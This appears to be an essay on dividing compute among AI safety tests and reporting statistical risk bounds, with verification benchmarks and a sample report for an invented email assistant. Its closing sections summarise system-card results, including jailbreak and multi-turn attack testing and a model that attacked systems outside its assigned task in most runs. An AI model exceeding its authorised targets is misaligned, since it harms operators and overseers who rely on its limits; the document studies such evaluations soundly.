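Suppose an AI agent edits 100 files for every payment it makes. It might damage a file or send money to the wrong account, and the developer can afford 11,000 test runs. If n₁ runs test edits, n₂ runs test payments and all of them are clean, the rule of three bounds the expected number of failures per 100 edits and one payment by

100 × 3/n₁ + 3/n₂

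One more editing run lowers this total by about 300/n₁², and one more payment run by about 3/n₂². The total is lowest when these reductions are equal, since otherwise moving a run from one kind of test to the other would lower it further. This gives n₁ = 10n₂, or 10,000 editing runs and 1,000 payment runs, which brings the total to 0.033.

The developer should therefore divide the runs in proportion to the square root of each failure's *exposure*, the number of occasions on which it could happen. Dividing them equally gives an overall bound of 0.055, because the bound on edits is too loose. Dividing them in proportion to exposure itself, with 10,891 runs on edits and 109 on payments, gives the same overall bound, because the bound on payments is too loose. *Another Solution for Some Optimum Allocation Problem* (2022) traces the mathematics behind the square-root rule to Tschuprow in 1923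 and Neyman in 1934.

The rule can also account for the severity of each failure and the compute each test uses. If a wrong payment does 100 times as much harm as a damaged file, the developer should run equal numbers of payment and editing tests. If the harms are equal but a payment test uses four times as much compute, the developer should run 20 editing tests for every payment test instead of ten.

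A developer who wants to estimate the average failure rate, rather than add up worst cases, needs a different rule. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) gives the standard one, which sets the number of runs for each group in proportion to its full share of use, multiplied by how much its results vary and divided by the square root of the compute per run. Share of use counts for more in this rule because random errors in different groups partly cancel. When an agent must pass milestones in order, the risks multiply instead of adding, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues proved that it is best to give the milestones that matter roughly equal numbers of runs.

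### Sharing the error allowance

The total of 0.033 is the sum of two separate 95% bounds, so it may hold with only about 90% confidence. Allowing each bound a 2.5% chance of error restores the 95%, but the 3.0 in the rule of three becomes 3.7 and the total rises to 0.041. Dividing the allowance among more bounds raises the constant only slowly. With 100 kinds of failure, and a 0.05% chance of error for each bound, it would be 7.6.

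A developer who will claim a bound only if every run is clean can avoid this cost. If the true failure rates are p₁ and p₂, the chance that every run is clean is at most

e^−(n₁p₁ + n₂p₂)

This probability is below 5% whenever n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ is more than about 3. The developer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the sum is at most 3. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the same reasoning for milestones.

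The two failure rates can't both be at their highest under this limit. In the worst case, one kind of failure accounts for the whole 3, so the total is at most the larger of 300/n₁ and 3/n₂, instead of their sum.

| Runs on edits and payments | Two 95% bounds added | Two 97.5% bounds added | Joint 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 and 1,000 | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.030 |
| 5,500 and 5,500 | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
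| 10,891 and 109 | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.028 |

With the joint bound, it is best to divide the runs in proportion to exposure. The runs then have the same mix of edits and payments as the agent's real work, so the developer is in effect testing all of that work at once. The rule of three gives a failure rate of at most 3 in 11,000 actions, or 0.028 failures per 101 actions.

However, 109 clean runs are weak evidence about payments alone, whose failure rate could still be almost 3%. A single failure of either kind also rules out any claim by this method. A developer who wants to report both bounds whatever the results has to accept the higher constant. The joint bound requires the developer to fix the number of runs of each kind in advance. Shifting runs from one kind to the other in response to results requires a method designed for that, such as a confidence sequence for each kind of failure.

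### When is another run worth its cost?

Under a *value-of-computation* rule, a developer continues a calculation only while the next step is expected to be worth more than it costs. Suppose a system will run a million times, each test costs 30 cents, and the developer would pay $1,000 to lower the bound by one expected failure. After n tests without a failure, the bound allows 3,000,000/n failures. The next test lowers it by about 3,000,000/n², which is worth 30 cents when n is 100,000, so the developer stops testing there.

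At that point the developer has spent $30,000, and the bound allows 30 failures. Doubling the number of tests would cost another $30,000 but lower the bound by only 15 failures, which is worth $15,000.

Deciding on tests one at a time works badly when the developer needs to pass a fixed limit. Showing that a failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean runs, and none of the first 2,994 is enough to pass, so a developer who judged each run separately would never start. It makes more sense to weigh the compute needed for the whole plan against its chance of success. If the true rate is half the limit, all 2,995 runs will be clean only 22% of the time, so a longer plan that tolerates a few failures may be a better use of compute.

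Checking progress can also take time. *Monitoring the progress of anytime problem-solving* (1996) presents a technique that accounts for the time spent checking, how much the algorithm's performance varies, how the value of an answer changes with time, and how accurately the current answer can be judged. Sound upper and lower bounds make the current answer easy to judge, but predicting how long it will take to close the gap between them is much harder.

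### Time limits for proofs

The 2,994 timeouts that Ladner and colleagues report from the certified-training experiment used about 830 machine-hours without producing a verdict.

Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) tried to stop such attempts early in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*. Every ten seconds, a machine-learning model predicted whether the verifier would finish within 600 seconds, using features such as the current bounds, the number of unstable units and the depth of the splits. If the model was more than 99% confident that time would run out, the attempt ended with the answer "unknown".

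Early stopping reduced running time by 64% on average across three verifiers, with few lost verdicts. On one set of 500 problems, α,β-CROWN settled 193 in 51.7 GPU-hours without early stopping and 192 in 2.5 GPU-hours with it. On another set, where almost every problem was solvable, early stopping saved only 20% of the time and lost 10 of 979 verdicts.

Stopping early can't make a bound false, because an abandoned property counts as unproven. But the model must be trained on attempts that ran to the full limit, so stopping early saves compute only on later problems of the same kind. Kaulen and colleagues simulated early stopping on attempts they had already completed.

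A shorter time limit would have achieved much of the largest saving without any predictions. If all 307 unsolved attempts used their full 600 seconds, the 193 solved ones took about 34 minutes in total, so at most 33 of them took more than a minute each. A one-minute limit would have solved at least 160 problems in less than six hours. The developer could then have decided whether the rest were worth more time.

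Another option is to check fewer cases for longer. For one of the classifiers in the certified-training experiment, checks on 14.3% of 10,000 images timed out. If the images are a random sample, sampling error adds about 0.8 percentage points to the upper bound on the vulnerable share. With 1,000 images it would add about 2.5 points, but each check could run ten times as long for the same maximum compute. Checking fewer images would give a tighter bound if the extra time reduced the uncertified share by more than about 1.7 points.

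### Restarting with a longer limit

Some programs must be given a time limit in advance and may return nothing useful if someone interrupts them. Russell and Zilberstein (1991), in *Composing Real-Time Systems*, introduced a way to make such a program interruptible by running it repeatedly with increasingly long time limits. The user keeps the best result from the finished runs.

Doubling the limit each time works well. With limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes, the 8-minute run finishes after 15 minutes in total and the 16-minute run after 31. A user who interrupts just before the 31st minute ends has a finished 8-minute run, which is slightly more than a quarter of the time spent. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) states the general result: at any time t, a run at least t/4 long has finished. (This doesn't apply before the first run ends.)

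If each limit is r times the previous one, the worst ratio of total time to the longest finished run approaches

r²/(r − 1)

The ratio is 4 when r is 2, and 4.5 when r is either 1.5 or 3. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) notes that no schedule can guarantee a ratio below 4. Adding a fixed amount to the limit each time is far worse. With limits of 1, 2, 3 minutes and so on, the 100-minute run finishes after a total of 5,050 minutes.

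If a developer can predict the deadline, they can choose the length of the first run so that a later run finishes just before it. The longest finished run then gets half the total time instead of a quarter.

The total running time is also lower if the verifier stops as soon as it reaches a verdict. If a proof needs slightly more than 8 minutes, the unsuccessful runs take 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 minutes and the next run succeeds after about 8 more. The total is about 23 minutes, less than three times what the proof needs.

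A verifier doesn't need to restart if it can save its unsolved parts and continue from them. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reuses saved parts across a series of related queries about a network. This generally makes verification much faster, but can slow it down if the saved collection grows too large.

### Searching for failures before trying to prove safety

Looking for a counterexample before attempting a proof usually makes sense, because attacks are quick. Suppose an attack takes 10 seconds and succeeds on 10% of problems, while a proof attempt takes 500 seconds and succeeds on 80%. Attacking first takes an average of 10 + 0.9 × 500 = 460 seconds per problem, while trying the proof first takes 500 + 0.2 × 10 = 502 seconds.

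A basic attack may find most of the failures that a stronger tool can find. On the 60 certified-training problems in the 2026 competition, SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples, as many as α,β-CROWN. But α,β-CROWN also proved 27 properties, while SuperSimple proved none. On problems like these, most of the budget should go to proofs once the quick attacks are finished.

Spending compute on better attacks is worthwhile when failures are well hidden. On a benchmark designed to hide counterexamples from attacks, SuperSimple found none and α,β-CROWN found 45. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, Vibecheck found 22 and PyRAT found one. No tool proved any property on that benchmark.

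For language models that are too large to verify, the choice is between red-teaming and random testing. Red-teaming should usually come first if the developer expects to find failures and fix them, because each fix means starting the random tests again.

### Using more than one tool

König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) compared eight verifiers on 79 networks in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* and found that no single tool was best on every problem. In one comparison, they divided the time limit for tools that need GPUs by 46.9 to match the higher price of renting GPUs.

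On the ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits, β-CROWN solved 18,907 problems and Marabou solved 9,457, but Marabou solved the most problems that no other tool could. A developer choosing a second tool should therefore consider how many problems it solves that the first cannot, not just how many it solves in total.

A tool with a low overall rank can also excel at one type of network. ACT came tenth in the 2026 competition, but it reported proving all 200 properties of the vision transformers, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. This result needs checking before anyone relies on it. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks, and Marabou's similar success on vision transformers in 2023 was later found to depend on unsound proofs.

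If two tools each get half of the computing power, every problem takes at most about twice as long as it would with the better tool alone. That slowdown is reasonable when nobody knows in advance which tool is better. If ten tools share the computing power equally, a problem could take ten times as long.

Ladner and colleagues say that running all the competition entries on Amazon's cloud is expensive, and two companies helped pay for it in 2026. They have published their evaluation platform so that teams can test their tools on their own servers. König and colleagues put the price of renting a GPU machine at $2.18 an hour. At that price, the 830 hours of unsuccessful proof attempts would cost about $1,800. Few AI developers publish what share of their computing goes to safety evaluation, so outsiders can't easily judge how well they divide it.

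### Making the system easier to verify

Redesigning a system can change its performance profile, whereas spending more compute moves the developer along the existing one. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks in the certified-training experiment differ mainly in width, and they show how much a redesign can matter.

| Network | Correct on ordinary images | Certified | Time spent on timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
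| Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 183 hours |
| Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 398 hours |

Choosing the standard network lowers ordinary accuracy by less than two points, raises certified accuracy by almost six and saves more than 200 hours. The smaller network isn't always better, though. On TinyImageNet, the wide network had more timeouts but slightly higher certified accuracy, 28.4% compared with 27.8%.

Changing how a model is used can have an even larger effect. In the search over a language model's possible answers to coding tasks, lowering the temperature and restricting the choice of tokens closed almost the whole gap between the bounds, while running the model five times as often closed less than half of it.

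Redesign is most attractive when further tightening takes a lot of compute and the developer expects to verify many versions. With five inputs, cutting the gap on a failure probability to a quarter takes about 256 times as much compute. A design that achieves the same reduction with the original amount of compute avoids that increase for every later version too. However, the developer has to check the redesigned system from the beginning, and it may be less useful than the old one.

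Sometimes the developer can keep the capable system and verify only a simple backup that can override it, such as a controller that stops a car. The proof then covers only the accidents that stopping the car can prevent.

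## How should a sound but loose bound be reported?

A compute budget often runs out while the upper and lower bounds on a risk are still far apart. The developer can report those bounds anyway, but "at most 2 failures in 10,000 runs" is easy to misread on its own. Readers also need the exact quantity bounded, the lower bound, the confidence level, the assumptions, the compute spent, the stopping rule and how the bounds changed over time.

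### A sample report

The report below is for an invented system called TenantDesk, which answers email for a housing office. The developer tested it with the betting method for sequential tests, placing half the stake on "no failure ever" and spreading the other half over failure rates up to 10 in 10,000.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | TenantDesk 2.1, with its instructions, tools and filters as of October 1, 2026. The result lapses if any of these change. |
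| Quantity bounded | The probability that an incoming email leads TenantDesk to send a tenant's personal data to the wrong person |
| Result | Between 0.0025 and 2.0 leaks per 10,000 emails |
| Confidence | 95% for both ends together, at every point in the test |
| Record | 1 leak in 50,000 runs, with one email from each conversation |
| Limit and verdict | At most 1 leak per 10,000 emails. Unresolved. |
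| Test inputs | A random sample of real emails from January to June 2026 |
| Judge | A program that checks each recipient against the office's access list. It caught all 200 leaks that staff planted. |
| Assumptions | The judge catches every leak. The chance of a leak stayed constant during the test and will be no higher in future use. |
| Not covered | People who write emails in order to provoke a leak |
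| Stopping rule, set in advance | Stop when the bounds settle the verdict, or after 50,000 runs |
| Compute spent | 1,250 GPU-hours |
| Compute needed for a "safe" verdict | About 1,400 more GPU-hours, if none of the next 57,000 runs causes a leak |

The developer would also publish the running best bounds, here in leaks per 10,000 emails. The one leak came on run 10,001.

| Runs | Leaks so far | Lower bound | Upper bound |
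|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 31.9 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 0.0025 | 3.6 |
| 30,000 | 1 | 0.0025 | 3.1 |
| 40,000 | 1 | 0.0025 | 2.4 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 0.0025 | 2.0 |

The lower bound is only 1 in 4 million because a single leak proves that leaks can happen but is weak evidence of how often they do.

Many people will read only one sentence of such a report, so that sentence should include the main assumptions. For example, it could say, "If future emails resemble those from early 2026 and our checker misses no leaks, we are 95% confident that at most 2 in 10,000 emails cause a leak."

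### Details that change the number

The same test record can give different bounds under different conventions. After 10,000 clean runs at a planned sample size, the usual one-sided 95% upper bound is 3.0 in 10,000. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 3.7 in 10,000, because the tester reserves half of the 5% for errors at the lower end. Nazeri and colleagues use two-sided intervals at 99% confidence, which would give 5.3 in 10,000 for the same runs.

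The report also has to define a "run". *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic tested 328 prompts with five responses each, and counted four prompts on which the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The share of such prompts is therefore between 0.33% and 3.09% with 95% confidence. Users receive individual responses, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones. Each of the four prompts could have produced between one and five, so the measured rate per response could be from 0.24% to 1.2%.

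Similar prompts also provide less information than independent ones. Suppose a benchmark has 520 prompts, with ten paraphrases of each of 52 templates. If results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's formula divides the number of prompts by 1.9, so they provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts.

This matters even more for red-teaming, where an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial. Kaur recommends also trying the attack on a model known to be unsafe. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one unsuccessful campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If it instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the odds fall by only a third. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a report gives only the success rate against unsafe models.

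### Common misreadings

An upper bound can be much higher than the simplest estimate. TenantDesk leaked data in 1 of 50,000 runs, so the simplest estimate of its leak rate is 0.2 in 10,000. The upper bound is ten times as high, at 2 in 10,000, because it has to allow for an unusually lucky test. For a million emails, that bound gives 200 leaks, which is the most the developer should expect under the stated assumptions, not a forecast.

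An upper bound can fall without the system getting safer. TenantDesk's bound fell from 31.9 to 2.0 while the system stayed the same.

A looser bound also doesn't mean that a system is riskier. A model with no failures in 1,000 runs has a 95% upper bound on its failure rate of 30 in 10,000, while a model with one failure in 10,000 runs has a bound of 4.7 in 10,000. This difference mostly reflects how much testing each model received, and the two could be equally safe. If both fail once in 10,000 runs on average, the first has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 runs without a failure.

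A test with one failure can still be good evidence of safety. Kaur compares a harm rate of 1% with one of 0.5%. No failures in 520 prompts would favour the lower rate by about 14 to 1, and one failure would still favour it by about 7 to 1, because a model with the 1% rate would typically fail about five times.

A timeout leaves the result unknown. If a verifier checks 100 images, proves 70 safe, finds counterexamples for 20 and runs out of time on 10, the share of vulnerable images is between 20% and 30%. If a report omits the timeouts, "70% verified" makes the network look worse than the evidence shows, and "only 20% broken" makes it look better.

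When the upper bound stops falling, the problem may be hard or the bound may already have reached the true risk. The lower bound can help distinguish these cases. If the upper bound on a failure probability has stayed at 4% for a day and the lower bound is 3.9%, further search can reduce the upper bound by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the lower bound is 0%, the true risk could be anywhere from 0% to 4%.

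Readers also tend to confuse a 95% confidence bound with a 95% Bayesian *credible* bound. Given the prior and the data, there is a 95% probability that the true failure rate is no higher than the credible bound. Suppose 90% of a developer's past systems failed in 1 of every 10,000 runs on average, and the other 10% failed in 1 of every 100. A new system from the same process passes 100 runs. By Bayes' rule, there is a 96% chance that it has the lower failure rate, so the developer can state a 95% credible bound of 1 in 10,000. The 95% confidence bound from the same runs is 295 in 10,000.

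Both bounds are correct. The credible bound uses the developer's track record, while the confidence bound comes from a method that is wrong at most 5% of the time, whatever the true failure rate is. If half of the past systems had been bad, the 96% would drop to 73% and the credible bound would rise to 1 in 100, but the confidence bound would stay the same. A developer who reports a credible bound should state the prior and show how the bound changes under a less favourable prior. *Don’t Pass@𝑘* recommends credible intervals for comparing language models' success rates, and found that its Bayesian method ranked models more stably than the usual measure. However, a poor choice of prior does more damage when the aim is to rule out a rare disaster than when it is to compare models.

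### Safe, unsafe or unresolved

Once someone has set a limit on risk, the verdict is "safe" if the upper bound is at or below the limit, "unsafe" if the lower bound is above it, and "unresolved" otherwise. The table applies this rule to a limit of 10 failures in 10,000 runs, with a planned number of runs and 95% confidence in each bound.

| Record | Lower bound (per 10,000) | Upper bound (per 10,000) | Verdict |
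|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 1,000 runs | 0 | 30 | Unresolved |
| 0 failures in 10,000 runs | 0 | 3.0 | Safe |
| 12 failures in 10,000 runs | 6.9 | 19.4 | Unresolved |
| 30 failures in 10,000 runs | 21.6 | 40.7 | Unsafe |

The system with 12 failures has a measured rate above the limit, but a system that meets the limit could easily produce the same record by bad luck.

The chance of a wrong verdict is at most 5%, even though each bound has a 5% chance of error, because only "unsafe" can be wrong when the true rate is within the limit and only "safe" can be wrong when it is above. "Safe" means only that the risk is within the limit under the stated assumptions.

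An "unresolved" verdict is useful only if evaluators have no reason to avoid it. In the neural network verification competition that Ladner and colleagues run, a wrong answer loses 15 times as many points as a correct one gains, and "unknown" scores zero. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the guess has a more than 93.75% chance of being correct. Without the penalty, a tool would expect a higher score from guessing every time than from answering "unknown".

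The 2026 competition also had an intermediate category for counterexamples. Because of rounding, an input may break a property on one computer and narrowly fail to break it on another. If a tool's counterexample missed by at most 0.0001 on the organisers' computer, the tool got full points. The organisers didn't use that result to penalise another tool that claimed to have proved the property.

### Who should bear the cost of "unresolved"?

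If a developer may deploy any system that nobody has shown to be unsafe, the easiest way to get a system deployed is to do no testing. If the developer must instead show that the system is safe, it can't release an untested system, so it has a reason to pay for tests or build a system that is easier to verify. The developer also usually has the best access to the system and profits from its release. These are good reasons to make the developer bear the cost of showing that the system is safe.

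Several existing proposals do so. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues count it as an error to certify a dangerous agent, but let the evaluator leave a safe one unresolved. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a set of rules for deployment decisions that never treat an unresolved claim as safe. (Nobody has yet tested whether these rules improve decisions.)

The verification competition follows the opposite rule and accepts a proof unless some tool produces a valid counterexample. This is practical for a contest because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once. But it would be a poor rule for deployment, since a faulty proof would stand until somebody found a failure.

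The main objection to putting the burden on developers is that some limits are too strict for any feasible test to verify. Kaur calculates that if testers can run only 100,000 independent trials, seeing no harm in any of them would less than double the odds that the harm rate is 5 in a million rather than 10 in a million. Requiring developers to prove such a limit by random testing would effectively ban even systems that meet it. Kaur suggests that developers should then state that testing can't show whether the system meets the limit, and identify the other evidence they rely on.

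Delay also harms the people who would have benefited from the system. Kaur's rule compares the harm from releasing an unsafe system with the harm from an unnecessary delay. If releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as harmful, the odds that the system is unsafe must be at most 1 to 100 before release. If the odds start even, it takes 915 clean tests to favour a harm rate of 0.5% over 1% by 100 to 1, and 92,097 to favour 0.005% over 0.01% by the same margin.

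The result depends heavily on who chooses the ratio. A developer bears most of the losses from delay but often only part of the harm, so it has a reason to choose a low ratio. A regulator or another independent body should therefore set the ratio before anyone sees the results.

An unresolved verdict can also leave room for a limited release. TenantDesk's upper bound of 2.0 leaks per 10,000 emails exceeds its limit, but a pilot with 500 emails would cause at most 0.1 leaks on average. The office could run the pilot while the developer continues testing.

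The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI strengthened its security controls once it determined that the model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also paused any internal work that did not comply with the new safeguards. It later concluded that the model did reach that level.

### Should developers publish loose bounds?

The main argument for publishing a loose bound is that it can't give false reassurance if its assumptions hold, whereas the statement "We observed no harmful outputs" can. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 still has a 59% chance of producing no harmful outputs on a benchmark of 520 prompts. The corresponding upper bound, 1 in 174, shows how little such a test can rule out. Kaur points out that developers already have the data needed to calculate this bound.

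One argument against reporting loose bounds is that readers may start to ignore them, especially if every developer reports a bound a thousand times above the level that matters. Developers can reduce this problem by stating what the bound rules out and how much more testing they would need to reach a useful verdict. Even if readers ignore a bound when it is reported, regulators and other researchers can use it later.

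A large number might also cause unnecessary alarm. A headline could turn "at most 30 in 10,000" into "AI fails up to 3,000 times in a million", even though the model has never failed a test. Publishing the lower bound and the number of runs makes this mistake less likely. But some concern may be justified, because the developer hasn't ruled out a rate that high.

Honest reporting can also put a developer at a disadvantage. A company that reports "at most 30 in 10,000" looks worse than a competitor that reports "0%", even if both had no failures in 1,000 runs. Requiring every developer to publish the number of failures and the number of independent runs would solve this, because anyone could then calculate comparable bounds.

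The most serious objection is that a precise number can distract readers from a doubtful assumption. A 95% bound does not account for a judge that misses half of the failures. Developers should show how the bound changes if a key assumption is wrong. For TenantDesk, a judge that catches only 90% of leaks would raise the upper bound from 2.0 to 2.2 in 10,000. If the test emails were unlike those in future use, the developer would have no bound on future leaks.

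### What guidance asks for in 2026

Recent guidance recommends that evaluators report uncertainty, but there is little official advice on how to interpret a test with no failures. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a draft guide for automated tests of language models, with comments open until March 31, 2026. The draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov.

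A separate NIST publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), covers the statistics in more depth. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, lists three common weaknesses in how evaluators analyse benchmark results: they may leave assumptions implicit, confuse different notions of performance, or measure uncertainty inaccurately. The publication recommends writing down an explicit statistical model, which can also estimate how difficult each question is and how much each source of variation contributes to the result.

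Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) leaves out both the interpretation of results and red-teaming, which are central to reporting a safety bound.

Safety cases could fill part of this gap. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to deploy, and a bound can be part of that evidence. Srivastava proposes labeling each piece of evidence with the exact system configuration it applies to, an expiry date and the components it depends on. Replacing a component would then invalidate only the evidence that depends on it. Kaur's more statistical template for reporting a clean red-team result includes exact counts, the unit of a trial, the upper confidence bound and the strongest claim the test can support.

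### What developers report

Frontier safety frameworks, in which AI companies set out when they will add safeguards, often describe their thresholds in words. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking, for example, if it can find new security flaws and turn them into attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without step-by-step human help. A bound on a failure rate can't show whether a model has crossed such a threshold unless someone first translates the description into a measurable event.

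System cards mix careful statistics with bare percentages. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives 95% intervals for its tests against a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. For attackers who adapt over several turns, it shows how often the model resists them as the number of attempts changes. This resembles the curve in the sample report, except that more attempts expose more failures instead of tightening a bound.

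But the card's table of misbehaviour in simulated workplaces contains several entries of 0.0% without an interval or the number of runs. The upper bound for such an entry would be 1% if it came from 300 independent runs, and 0.1% if it came from 3,000. In one row, the rate of service disruption was 0.0% without a policy telling the model when to ask for confirmation, and 0.3% with the policy. Readers can't tell from the table whether the policy increased disruption or the difference was chance.

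In the card, OpenAI is more careful about a test of whether the model would attack systems outside its assigned task. GPT-6 Astra never did, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI warns that this result doesn't show that the model would respect every boundary in real use, because the test involved only two planted targets and unusually difficult hacking problems. OpenAI also reported in its launch announcement that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in "0% of cases".

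Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly the trials depended on one another.

Other assessments use words instead of numbers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested whether an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research. METR (2026) was "uncertain" but thought it "unlikely" that the model could do so fully. Words are a reasonable way to express a judgement based on tests, interviews and a questionnaire, but readers can't tell what probability METR meant by "unlikely". METR does provide much of the other information readers need, including when it made its observations, what access it had and that Anthropic could review and edit the text.

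Verbal ratings also make it hard to separate higher risk from greater uncertainty. Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk from Claude Opus 5 as "very low", partly because it had given the same rating to Claude Fable 5, and Opus 5 is no more capable overall. If the company rated a later model "low", readers couldn't tell from the word alone whether it had found new evidence of danger or had only become less certain. With numerical bounds, greater uncertainty alone would raise the upper bound without raising the lower one, while new evidence of danger could raise both.
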